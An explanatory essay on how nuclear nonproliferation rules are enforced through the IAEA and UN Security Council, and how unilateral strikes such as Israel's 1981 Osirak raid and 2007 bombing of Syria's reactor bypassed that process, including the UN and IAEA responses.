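# Military strikes on nuclear programs in place of collective enforcement

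## How are nuclear rules meant to be enforced, and what does a strike replace?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether those members keep that promise. If one of them breaks it, the matter goes to the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members can impose sanctions or authorize war. Action that the Council decides or authorizes is called collective enforcement.

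Some governments have attacked nuclear sites without authorization from the UN Security Council. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Such enforcement by a state, alone or with an ally, is called self-help. These cases also matter for artificial intelligence, because any international agreement to limit it would have to settle who acts against violators.

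The easiest way to see what self-help replaces is to follow a single violation along the official route. That takes a little physics first.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a state that chooses uranium has to raise that share. It usually does this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed (Congressional Research Service, *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2015). Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%.

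The plutonium route to a bomb requires a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The danger a reactor poses therefore depends on its design and on what happens to the fuel. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran began redesigning its Arak reactor so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and had to send the spent fuel abroad. The worry about the Iraqi and Syrian reactors was plutonium, while the worry about Iran has mostly been uranium enrichment.

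The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, either 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

### From inspection to finding

Now imagine a state that runs a declared enrichment plant and secretly builds a second one inside a mountain.

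Like every NPT member without nuclear weapons, it has signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check that none of this material goes into weapons. The IAEA's model agreement requires the state to keep its own accounts of the material, which inspectors then verify.

The inspectors may not know that the second plant exists. Finding a clandestine site usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks, as Olli Heinonen, its former head of safeguards, explains in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The agency relies partly on tips from governments and on satellite images. But inspectors might wipe a surface at the declared plant and find uranium particles enriched well beyond anything the state has reported.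 The IAEA calls unreported material in a sample an anomaly, and it also counts a refusal to let inspectors in as one. The state then gets a chance to explain.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, with no vote at either step. The Board, which has 35 member states, then judges the case.

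Under the model agreement, the Board can act if inspectors cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone into weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this rule to the negotiators' worry that inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. In his reading, the Board still needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. For a hidden enrichment plant, he expects the Board to conclude that diversion is the most likely explanation. The Board stopped short of a noncompliance finding in two smaller cases, South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005–2008), where the state had failed to declare nuclear material or activities.

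There is no agreed definition of noncompliance, which leaves a lot of room for politics. In *The IAEA and Syria*, Hibbs (2011) argued that this gap was why many governments let other considerations decide their votes on Syria that year. He also warned that a strict definition would show cheats exactly how far they could go.

The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* sets a lenient voting rule. Two-thirds of the governors, or 24 of 35, make a quorum, and a finding needs only a simple majority of those who vote yes or no. A tie fails. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Nineteen votes are just over half of the full Board, but four would have been enough against three opponents. No member has a veto, so the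 finding passed even though China and Russia voted against it.

### A finding is not yet a referral

Our imagined state is now officially in breach. The Security Council, however, may still have received nothing from the Board.

The Statute says the Board "shall" report any noncompliance it finds to the Council and to the UN General Assembly, but the model agreement says it "may". Carlson argues that "may" was only meant to let the Board report when it had strong suspicions but no definitive proof, and that the Board must report once it has made a finding. UNIDIR's paper interprets "may" as leaving the report to the Board's discretion in practice.

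Carlson is probably right about the law, but Heinonen's reading correctly describes what the Board does. In the third paragraph of its June 2025 resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board plainly found noncompliance, but in the sixth it put off deciding the "timing and content" of the report to the Council. It used nearly the same wording a year later in another resolution, IAEA (2026). The Board approved the referral on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. Reuters noted in The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* that the referral needed a separate resolution.

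In the joint statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors (France, Germany, the UK and the United States) called reporting a mandatory obligation under the Statute and listed the meetings at which the Board had deferred it. They explained that members had wanted to give Iran time to change course. This is a real reason to vote on the finding and the referral separately, because the Board can bargain with a referral it has not yet made. But separate votes also let a majority put off referring a finding for as long as it likes.

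*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* says the final steps of Article XII.C can happen one after another or at once. In June 2011, the Board found Syria in noncompliance and referred the case in a single resolution. With Iran, it had passed a noncompliance resolution in 2005 and waited until 2006 to refer the case.

The Council can legally act without a referral. Any UN member can bring a dispute to it under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, and the IAEA has a separate duty to notify it of questions within the Council's competence, even if no one has breached an agreement. A referral adds a technical record and the political weight of an IAEA vote. The IAEA's own penalties are comparatively mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, or suspend a persistent violator from the privileges of membership.

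### Where the veto bites

In New York the rules change. The Council can put the case on its agenda and hear the Director General with nine votes out of fifteen, since these are procedural matters and no veto applies. Everything after that is substantive, and a substantive decision takes nine votes including the "concurring votes" of China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States. (In practice an abstention by one of the five does not block a resolution. A vote against does.)

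Three decisions lie ahead, though the Council can combine them in one resolution:

- Under Article 39 it determines that the secret plant amounts to a threat to the peace.
- Under Article 41 it can impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. UN members have to carry these out.
- Under Article 42 it can turn to military force, if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate or have proved so. It does not have to try them first.

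The UN Charter calls for members to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements. No state ever concluded one, so in practice the Council authorizes willing governments to use force.

A single permanent member can stop the process at any of the three. If our imagined state is friendly with Russia or the United States, its case may get a long public debate and nothing more. In 2011, Hibbs expected no Security Council action on Syria because Russia and China had already voted against the referral in Vienna. The 2026 referral of Iran faces the same obstacle. It imposes no new sanctions by itself, and Russia or China could veto further measures, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the veto, called snapback. This procedure restored earlier UN sanctions in September 2025 without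 a vote that anyone could veto, but the Council had agreed to it ten years earlier.

A permanent member can also use its veto to block any Council penalty for an attack on a nuclear site, whether it or an ally carried out the attack. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

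The rules allow for quick action. The IAEA Board can normally meet on 72 hours' notice, and faster in exceptional circumstances, while Security Council members must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Enforcement takes months or years because of arguments with the accused state and the search for votes. Findlay concluded in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) that no case to that date had followed the process in the Statute and the safeguards agreements. He thought this was less alarming than it sounds, and preferred skilful statecraft to a rigid formula.

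### What a strike skips

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

Attacks on nuclear sites can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an armed attack that the striker believes is imminent, such as one by missiles already fuelled for launch. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Bombing a half-built reactor is preventive, because its owner would still have to finish and run it, extract plutonium and build a weapon before launching a nuclear attack. Politicians often use "pre-emptive" for both, which makes preventive strikes sound more urgent than they were. Lawyers have long disputed whether self-defence can justify either kind.

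A strike replaces much more of the official route than Article 42, its last step. The attacking government decides for itself what the evidence shows, whether the accused state has had a fair chance to explain, how serious the threat is and whether sanctions might still work. The official route gives these judgments to different bodies, and the accused state has a chance to answer before the Board votes.

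Strikes have come at different stages of the enforcement process. Carlson counts six states that the Board had found in noncompliance by 2022, beginning with Iraq in 1991, so the attacks of the 1980s all came before the Board had made any such finding. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases because it includes South Korea and Egypt.) In Syria, the strike came before any inspection of the site because inspectors did not know about the reactor. In Iran, by contrast, a safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974 (IAEA 2025), and inspectors regularly visited Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*. By the time of the 2026 war, they had been without access to key sites since the previous June, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

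The 1991 bombing of Iraq differs from the other strikes because the Security Council had authorized force, though to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. No one had authorized the coalition to enforce safeguards, and the IAEA Board's finding against Iraq came after the war.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Under safeguards? | Finding or referral first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | Neither |
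| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | Neither |
| 1984–1988 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Agreement in force; reactors unfinished | Neither |
| January–February 1991 | US-led coalition | Tuwaitha research centre and other sites, Iraq | Partly; some sites were secret | Neither; finding later in 1991 |
| September 2007 | Israel | Reactor at Dair Alzour, Syria | No; Syria had not declared it | Neither; both in June 2011 |
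| June 2025 | Israel, then also the United States | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Yes | Finding one day before the first strikes; referral in September 2026 (an earlier referral dates from 2006) |
| From February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Nuclear facilities in Iran | Agreement in force; no access to key sites | Finding in June 2025; referral in September 2026 |

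## Why did Israel bomb the inspected Osirak reactor in 1981, and how did the UN respond?

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Israel destroyed it on 7 June 1981, when it was nearly finished. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Tuwaitha since 1973 and had never reported a breach, so the agency's Board of Governors had not found Iraq in noncompliance and had nothing to refer to the Security Council. Israel attacked because it did not believe that inspections could keep Iraq from getting a bomb.

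### The reactor and its fuel

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, described the site at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Osirak, which the Iraqis called Tamuz-1, was a 40-megawatt pool reactor. Iraq also had a much smaller French reactor, Tamuz-2, and a Soviet one that had been running since 1967. The French reactors used weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of it in June 1980. Inspectors checked the fuel on arrival and again in January 1981, and found none missing.

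Twelve kilograms of this fuel contain about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. But at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), Israel's ambassador Yehuda Blum said that France had promised about 80 kilograms of fuel in all, and that two shipments totalling 24 kilograms were due soon. Iraq would then have held 36 kilograms, containing about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, which is enough for a bomb by both the IAEA's measure and Israel's.

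### Israel's case

Blum began with Iraq's intentions. Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused even an armistice. In 1974 it had asked for a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. When that request failed, it settled for Osirak. In 1979 France tried to persuade Iraq to take less enriched fuel, but Iraq insisted on the original deal. Blum also asked why a country with so much oil would need a large nuclear program. He cited a 1975 report in a Lebanese weekly that Saddam Hussein had called Iraq's purchase of nuclear technology the first Arab attempt at nuclear armament.

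Israel based the date of the attack on the fuel schedule, expecting Osirak to start up within weeks, and by the beginning of September at the latest. Blum said that bombing the reactor once it was running would have covered Baghdad in radioactive fallout and gravely harmed at least tens of thousands of people. He said Israel spared the two smaller reactors for the same reason, because they were already operating.

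This explains why Israel struck in June, but it does not show that Iraq was close to having a bomb. Blum himself said Iraq would be capable of making nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s. The raid was preventive, because Israel was running out of time to bomb the reactor without contaminating a city with radiation.

Israel also said it had tried diplomacy. Blum listed appeals to the European suppliers, friendly governments, and the UN General Assembly and its disarmament committee, and said all of them went unheeded. He did not claim in that speech that Israel had ever asked the IAEA Board or the Security Council to act against the reactor. Iraq, however, had written to the Council in July 1980 to warn that Israel was preparing an air strike.

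Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, replied that Iraq had met all its obligations. It had ratified the NPT in 1969 and agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear activities in 1972. Hammadi quoted a former French foreign minister's remark that Iraq was the thirty-fifth country to buy a nuclear research reactor. Israel had refused to join the NPT, kept its own reactor at Dimona away from IAEA inspectors and, according to a CIA document Hammadi cited, had already produced nuclear weapons. France told the Council that it knew of no reason to doubt Iraq's compliance.

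The United States took a position between the two. In *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), Acting Secretary of State Walter Stoessel told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Washington had "serious misgivings" about where the Iraqi program was heading, but he thought Israel still had diplomatic options.

### Would inspectors have noticed?

Iraq could have tried to get a bomb out of Osirak in two ways, and the IAEA had to guard against both.

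Iraq could have taken the fresh fuel and extracted the highly enriched uranium. This possibility caused little dispute. Inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements and measured the enrichment to make sure no one had swapped in dummies. Once the reactor was running, they could look for the blue glow that working fuel gives off under water. Even the IAEA's fiercest critic accepted that these checks worked.

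Alternatively, Iraq could have made plutonium by placing natural or depleted uranium in and around the reactor core. Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, said that this would go unnoticed. JTA reported in *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms* that the State Department admitted he had warned it about Iraq the year before.

Richter told the senators how Iraq could make plutonium undetected. Iraq had 100 tons of yellowcake, a raw form of uranium that safeguards did not cover. With equipment bought from Italy, it could turn the yellowcake into uranium metal, irradiate the metal in Osirak and then separate the plutonium in shielded rooms called "hot cells". As long as Iraq said that these facilities contained no nuclear material, inspectors had no right to enter them. Inspectors came only about three times a year and gave several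 weeks' notice. There were no cameras, and Iraq could clear the reactor of evidence within days. Iraq could also reject individual inspectors, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out inspections there. Richter estimated that Iraq could produce 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least two bombs.

Eklund held that the IAEA or French technicians on the site would detect secret work "with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*. A rebuttal printed in the Senate hearings later gave the details. It appeared under the IAEA's name, although its wording shows that US officials wrote it and then checked it with the agency. Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, also gave details in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, where he pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq.

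Their main answer was that Richter had described inspections of an unfinished reactor with too little fuel for a bomb. Gruemm said the agency would have sent inspectors every two weeks once Iraq held a significant quantity of fresh fuel, and would later have used automatic cameras to cover the gaps between visits. Iraq's safeguards agreement already allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each French-supplied reactor, some of it unannounced.

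Gruemm also thought the plutonium scheme would be hard to hide. To make one or two significant quantities a year (8 to 16 kilograms), Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 uranium elements in the core and more in a blanket around it. Anyone looking into the pool would see them. The reactor would also have used several full loads of fuel a year. Only France could supply that fuel, and it had promised to tell the IAEA about deliveries in advance. French technicians were expected to stay for several years.

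Israel's claim that it had destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres below the reactor was quickly discredited. Israel later corrected the depth to four metres, and Eklund explained that the space was the vault for the machinery that moved the control rods. Inspectors knew about it, and its thick concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

The IAEA had the stronger argument about the reactor itself, mainly because Iraq depended on France for fuel. But its case relied on checks that were only planned. The US officials agreed with Richter that the existing checks would not have been enough once Osirak was running, and Iraq had only indicated that it would accept stricter ones if other countries did too.

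Richter had a stronger case about the rest of Iraq. He told the senators that the IAEA did not look for clandestine operations. The officials did not deny it, but replied that inspectors could not reasonably search a whole country for undeclared material, and that Iraq would violate the NPT if it failed to report any. A duty to report is a poor safeguard against a government that has decided to cheat. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment program.

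Better inspections could not meet another objection. Gruemm quoted the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who called safeguards "good and reasonable as long as it is respected" but noted that a country could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Iraq could have collected the fuel, learned to run the reactor, and then legally expelled the inspectors. Gruemm took the point seriously, writing that detection deters a government only if it expects the Security Council to punish it, and he asked whether the Council's part of the system worked as well as the inspectors' part. So even if Richter was wrong, Israel had reason to distrust safeguards if it doubted that anyone would act when inspectors raised an alarm.

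### The raid

Fourteen US-built aircraft took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai and flew low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Eight F-16s carried the bombs, and six F-15s escorted them. The planes hit Osirak at 6:37 p.m. Baghdad time. Israel had chosen to strike late on a Sunday because it believed the workers would have gone home. The death toll is usually given as ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, although Hammadi spoke of "many civilian casualties" at the time.

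The Israeli strike was the second attack on the site in nine months. An Iranian raid in September 1980 had done little damage, but it led Iraq to restrict access and black out the buildings. Inspectors who came in January 1981 did part of their work by flashlight. The next inspection was due in early June, but the IAEA had postponed it to the end of the month because of meetings in Vienna, so it had not taken place when Israel bombed the reactor.

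Inspectors reached Tuwaitha on 18 June but could not get to the damaged building because of suspected unexploded bombs. Iraq offered to let them in if they signed a waiver, but they could not sign it. Gruemm reported that when they returned in November, they found all 39 French fuel assemblies. Thirty-eight were in the pool of the small reactor that Israel had spared. The raid had wrecked Iraq's means of making plutonium at Tuwaitha but left its highly enriched uranium intact. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

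### Resolution 487

Iraq took the attack to the Security Council, which debated it at nine meetings and voted unanimously on 19 June. The text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), has seven clauses. In them, the Council:

1. strongly condemns the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and the norms of international conduct;
2. calls on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future;
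3. considers the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime;
4. recognizes the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear programs for peaceful purposes;
5. calls on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards "urgently";
6. considers Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction;
7. asks the Secretary-General to report regularly on how the resolution is carried out.

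The Council imposed no sanctions. It did not invoke Chapter VII of the Charter, the legal basis for sanctions, or call the raid an act of aggression. It set no amount or deadline for the redress and named nobody to assess the damage.

The fifth clause called on Israel to accept the kind of inspections it had just declared inadequate. Israel has never opened Dimona to such inspections. On redress, Blum asked what reward was due to a country "for coldly planning the nuclear obliteration of another country". He said Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

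During the debate, Blum cited the British jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had written that the Charter could not oblige a state to let its attacker strike "the first and perhaps fatal blow". Iraq's delegate then read out the full passage, which did not support Israel's claim to self-defence in the way Blum had suggested. Waldock wrote that states must first take grave threats to the UN, and he allowed a first strike only if UN action was obstructed, delayed or inadequate and the attack was "manifestly imminent".

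### What the United States kept out

Hammadi had asked the Council to go much further by imposing mandatory sanctions under Chapter VII and ordering all states, especially the United States, to stop any military aid that might encourage Israeli aggression. According to the Soviet delegate, most speakers in the debate wanted decisive measures of some kind.

After the vote, Hammadi told the UN Security Council that the resolution had no sanctions because of "the veto power of the United States". No one had cast a veto, but everyone knew that the United States could, and this was enough to shape the draft before the vote. Japan called the result the "minimum common elements" of what states had said, while the Soviet Union called the lack of sanctions a serious flaw.

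Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, was fairly open about the bargain. She said the United States was shocked by the raid and ready to condemn it, and would support reasonable steps by the Council, but would not approve anything that "harmed Israel's basic interests" or was unfairly punitive. She thanked Hammadi for his cooperation in the negotiations, and another delegate cited Iraq's acceptance of the draft as a reason to vote for it. Iraq had evidently preferred a unanimous condemnation to a stronger draft that would fail.

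Kirkpatrick then narrowed what the United States had agreed to in the unanimous resolution. She said that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open what Washington would say about a strike after diplomacy had failed. She also said that the question of redress depended on the "full legal context" of relations in the region. Another Council member interpreted the vote differently, as rejecting any right to attack a country on a guess about what its research might lead to.

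The United States imposed only a small penalty of its own, holding back four F-16s while Congress looked into the raid. Stoessel told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that, as he understood it, other deliveries of military equipment continued. He said the administration had not decided whether Israel had broken the terms on which it received American weapons, and that the issue was "political rather than legal".

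Hammadi predicted that blocking sanctions would "encourage the aggressor to repeat acts of aggression". Blum expected the resolution to encourage Saddam Hussein.

### The General Assembly and Israel's place in the IAEA

In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, Iraq got stronger language. The Assembly adopted Resolution 36/27 in November 1981 by 109 votes to two, with 34 abstentions, according to the Assembly for Peace's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024). Only Israel and the United States voted against. The resolution called on all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, and on the Security Council to investigate Israel's nuclear activities and take "effective enforcement action". But the Assembly could only recommend these steps, and the Council imposed no sanctions over the raid.

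Two days after the raid, Eklund told the IAEA Board that the safeguards system itself was under attack. On 12 June, with the United States voting against, the Board condemned Israel and declared its continuing confidence in safeguards. It also asked the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, to consider suspending Israel's membership rights.

That September the IAEA's General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel and postponed the question of suspension for a year. In 1982 it voted 41 to 39 to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which shut the delegation out of the meeting. The American delegation walked out in protest, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency's work. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

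The Statute provides these penalties for members that break the rules, and here members directed them at a state for bombing an inspected reactor. Technical assistance mattered little to Israel. The threat to its membership mattered more, but if the IAEA had carried it out, the agency could have lost American money and expertise, which would have been harder than keeping Israel as a member.

### The Begin doctrine

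Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid at a press conference within days, saying that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine. Hammadi told the UN Security Council that Begin had also threatened to attack again if Iraq started rebuilding Osirak.

The doctrine turns a single raid into a standing policy. It does not require that an attack be imminent, that inspectors find a breach or that the UN Security Council fail to act, and Israel alone decides who counts as an enemy and what counts as developing a weapon. Ireland's delegate told the Council that his government found the claim to a right to act this way again "deeply worrying". The Council responded in the second clause of Resolution 487, which called on Israel to refrain from future attacks and threats.

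Later Israeli governments kept the policy and applied it in Syria in 2007 and in Iran in 2025 and 2026. They were not always as open about it as Begin, who announced the Osirak raid within a day and defended it in public. Israel did not officially admit to bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018.

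## Why did the 2011 referral of Syria's bombed reactor lead to nothing?

On 6 September 2007, Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that IAEA inspectors had never seen, although they knew Osirak well. Most accounts call the site Al Kibar, while IAEA documents call it Dair Alzour. The IAEA Board referred Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, almost four years after the strike, and the Council took no action.

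### Why nobody told the IAEA

George W. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that a foreign intelligence partner gave Washington photographs of the Syrian building in the spring of 2007. The building looked very much like the Yongbyon reactor that makes plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the Syrian building.

The CIA told Bush it had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Its analysts had not found the other facilities Syria would need to turn plutonium into a bomb. Vice President Dick Cheney still wanted the United States to strike, but by his own account in *In My Time* (2011), no one else at the meeting agreed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates opposed a surprise attack, and recalls in *Duty* (2014) that false intelligence about Iraq's weapons had badly damaged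 American credibility.

Bush chose a diplomatic plan: the United States would expose the reactor, demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, and keep force in reserve. Olmert rejected the plan. Elliott Abrams, then a White House adviser on the Middle East, writes in *Tested by Zion* (2013) that Israel objected because, once the reactor was public knowledge, Assad could protect the site and prolong the talks until the reactor was running.

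This argument had some merit. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, said in 2026 that the reactor had only needed to be loaded with fuel, according to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026). But Syria would have found a standing reactor much harder to explain away than a cleared site, and Israel could still have bombed it if Syria had refused to let inspectors in. Israel would, however, have lost surprise and perhaps the chance to strike before the reactor contained radioactive fuel.

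### A strike that nobody wanted to discuss

Israel destroyed the building in a night raid and said nothing about it. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes after they dropped their munitions on empty land. A few weeks later, Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. Syria complained to the UN about the violation of its airspace, but it did not seek a condemnation like the one Iraq won in 1981. North Korea protested loudly, while most Arab governments kept quiet.

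Assad had good reasons to say little. If he had protested the strike internationally, people would have asked to see the ruins. He would also have had to explain to Syrians why he was not retaliating. Israel counted on this, and Bush writes that Olmert wanted secrecy so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate.

The United States also kept the secret until 24 April 2008, when intelligence officials briefed Congress and the press. They showed photographs taken inside the building during construction, and said that North Korea had helped build the reactor and that it had been close to operating. They repeated the CIA's earlier judgments on the reactor and the weapons program. They said the United States had waited because publicity might have provoked Syria into retaliating. The United States first briefed the IAEA that month, more than seven months after the bombing, according to Crail's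 *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*.

### Investigating a building that was gone

By the time of the 2011 referral, Syria had removed most of the evidence. Within seven weeks of the raid, workers had covered parts of the ruin, taken out equipment, then demolished and buried what was left. The IAEA Director General's report of 24 May 2011, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, gives the fullest account of what inspectors could still establish.

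Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples from the site contained graphite, stainless steel and a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria then refused to let them return, or to show them the debris, the building's plans or three other locations that appeared connected with it. It argued that the sites were military and that it owed the IAEA no more information. The agency replied that safeguards agreements of this kind have no exemption for military sites.

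The agency worked largely from satellite images and photographs. The building's dimensions matched those of the Yongbyon reactor, which produces 25 megawatts of heat. Pictures taken just after the bombing showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. From photographs of the reactor vessel, the agency estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels. A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so the Syrian reactor could have produced perhaps 6 or 7 kilograms in a year of steady running, slightly less than a significant quantity.

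The agency also checked Syria's explanations one by one:

| Syria's explanation | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|
| The building had a missile-related purpose. | Its layout, materials and openings were unsuited to assembling, storing or launching missiles. |
| The river pumps supplied a civilian water plant 5 km away. | Before the raid, the pipes ran to the building. Syria connected the pumps to the water plant afterwards. |
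| The area had too little electricity for a reactor. | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and its supply was possibly sufficient. |
| The uranium particles came from Israel's missiles. | The shape and distribution of the particles made this improbable. |
| Syria bought barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms. | The shipping papers gave acid filtration as its use, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the raid. |

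The water pipes are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Syria's claim that the bombed building was for missiles. A missile building doesn't need that much cooling water, and Syria rearranged the pipes to fit its claim only after the building was gone.

Still, the case had gaps. The graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor. The agency could not trace the uranium or say what the three other locations were for. Much of the imagery came from governments, though the agency bought a radar image to check some of it. Israel, which could have told inspectors what its munitions contained, had given them no additional information.

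The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. Hibbs reported that the agency's safeguards experts were virtually certain it was a reactor, and that cautious IAEA lawyers had added the words "very likely".

### The vote in Vienna

On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in noncompliance and refer it to the Security Council. Eleven members abstained and Mongolia was absent, so fewer than half of the 35 members voted in favour. China and Russia voted against, along with Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela.

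Russia's main objection was that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". A diplomat from one of the abstaining countries made a similar argument to Crail and added that the legal basis was fragile. Others disliked the IAEA's dependence on foreign intelligence. *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (Hibbs, 2011) links this unease to the 2003 Iraq war, which the United States launched on intelligence that contradicted the IAEA and turned out to be wrong.

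The agency could have strengthened its case by demanding a special inspection, which its safeguards agreements allow when ordinary access is inadequate. It had done so only twice, in Romania in 1992 at the government's own request and in North Korea in 1993. The United States urged Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, to demand one in Syria, but he did not. Heinonen, who had led the investigation until 2010, called a special inspection the "logical step". Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, told Crail that a Syrian refusal would have given the referral "much more substance". Hibbs suggests that Amano was patient with Syria because he had only narrowly won his post, against opposition from developing countries.

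Hibbs heard from people in the boardroom that the United States had canvassed support for a resolution that would find Syria in noncompliance without immediately referring it to the Security Council, but dropped the idea because only one more country would have voted yes. The prospect of Council action therefore probably did not deter most of the abstainers. They doubted the evidence or the sponsors' motives, or saw no urgency.

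The IAEA's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), also noted Amano's regret that governments had withheld information and that force had been used before inspectors could establish the facts. It did not mention Israel. Amano was blunter in his speech to the Board, saying the case should have been reported to the agency "rather than force being used", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* (2011).

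### What stopped the Security Council

The UN Secretary-General passed the file to the Security Council on 16 June, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011). Council members discussed it privately in July, after an IAEA official briefed them, but agreed on nothing. The Council never adopted a resolution on the reactor.

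The simplest explanation is that China and Russia, which had voted against the referral in Vienna, would have vetoed any resolution. But the sponsors might not have found the nine votes needed to pass one. Brazil, India and South Africa, which had abstained in Vienna, also had seats on the Security Council. In October 2011, those three and Lebanon abstained on a draft condemning Syria's violence against protesters. The draft received exactly nine votes, and China and Russia vetoed it. A resolution on the reactor would probably have needed all nine governments that voted for that draft.

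The uprising against Assad, which had begun that March, further reduced the chance that the Security Council would act on the referral. The day before the Board voted, France, Germany, Portugal and the UK circulated a draft Security Council resolution on the crackdown, but soon withdrew it because China and Russia threatened a veto. The nuclear resolution therefore looked to some like part of the same campaign against Assad. One ambassador told Hibbs that it was "meant to further the goal of regime change". A senior Western official denied any direct link, but the timing made the denial hard to believe.

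Russia and China were also thinking of Libya. In March 2011 they had abstained when the Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, and had then watched NATO help the rebels fight Muammar Gaddafi. The Board's resolution on Syria included the phrase "concerns regarding the maintenance of international peace and security", which closely resembles the language of Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Hibbs attributes Russia's vote to Libya and to Moscow's comfortable relationship with Damascus.

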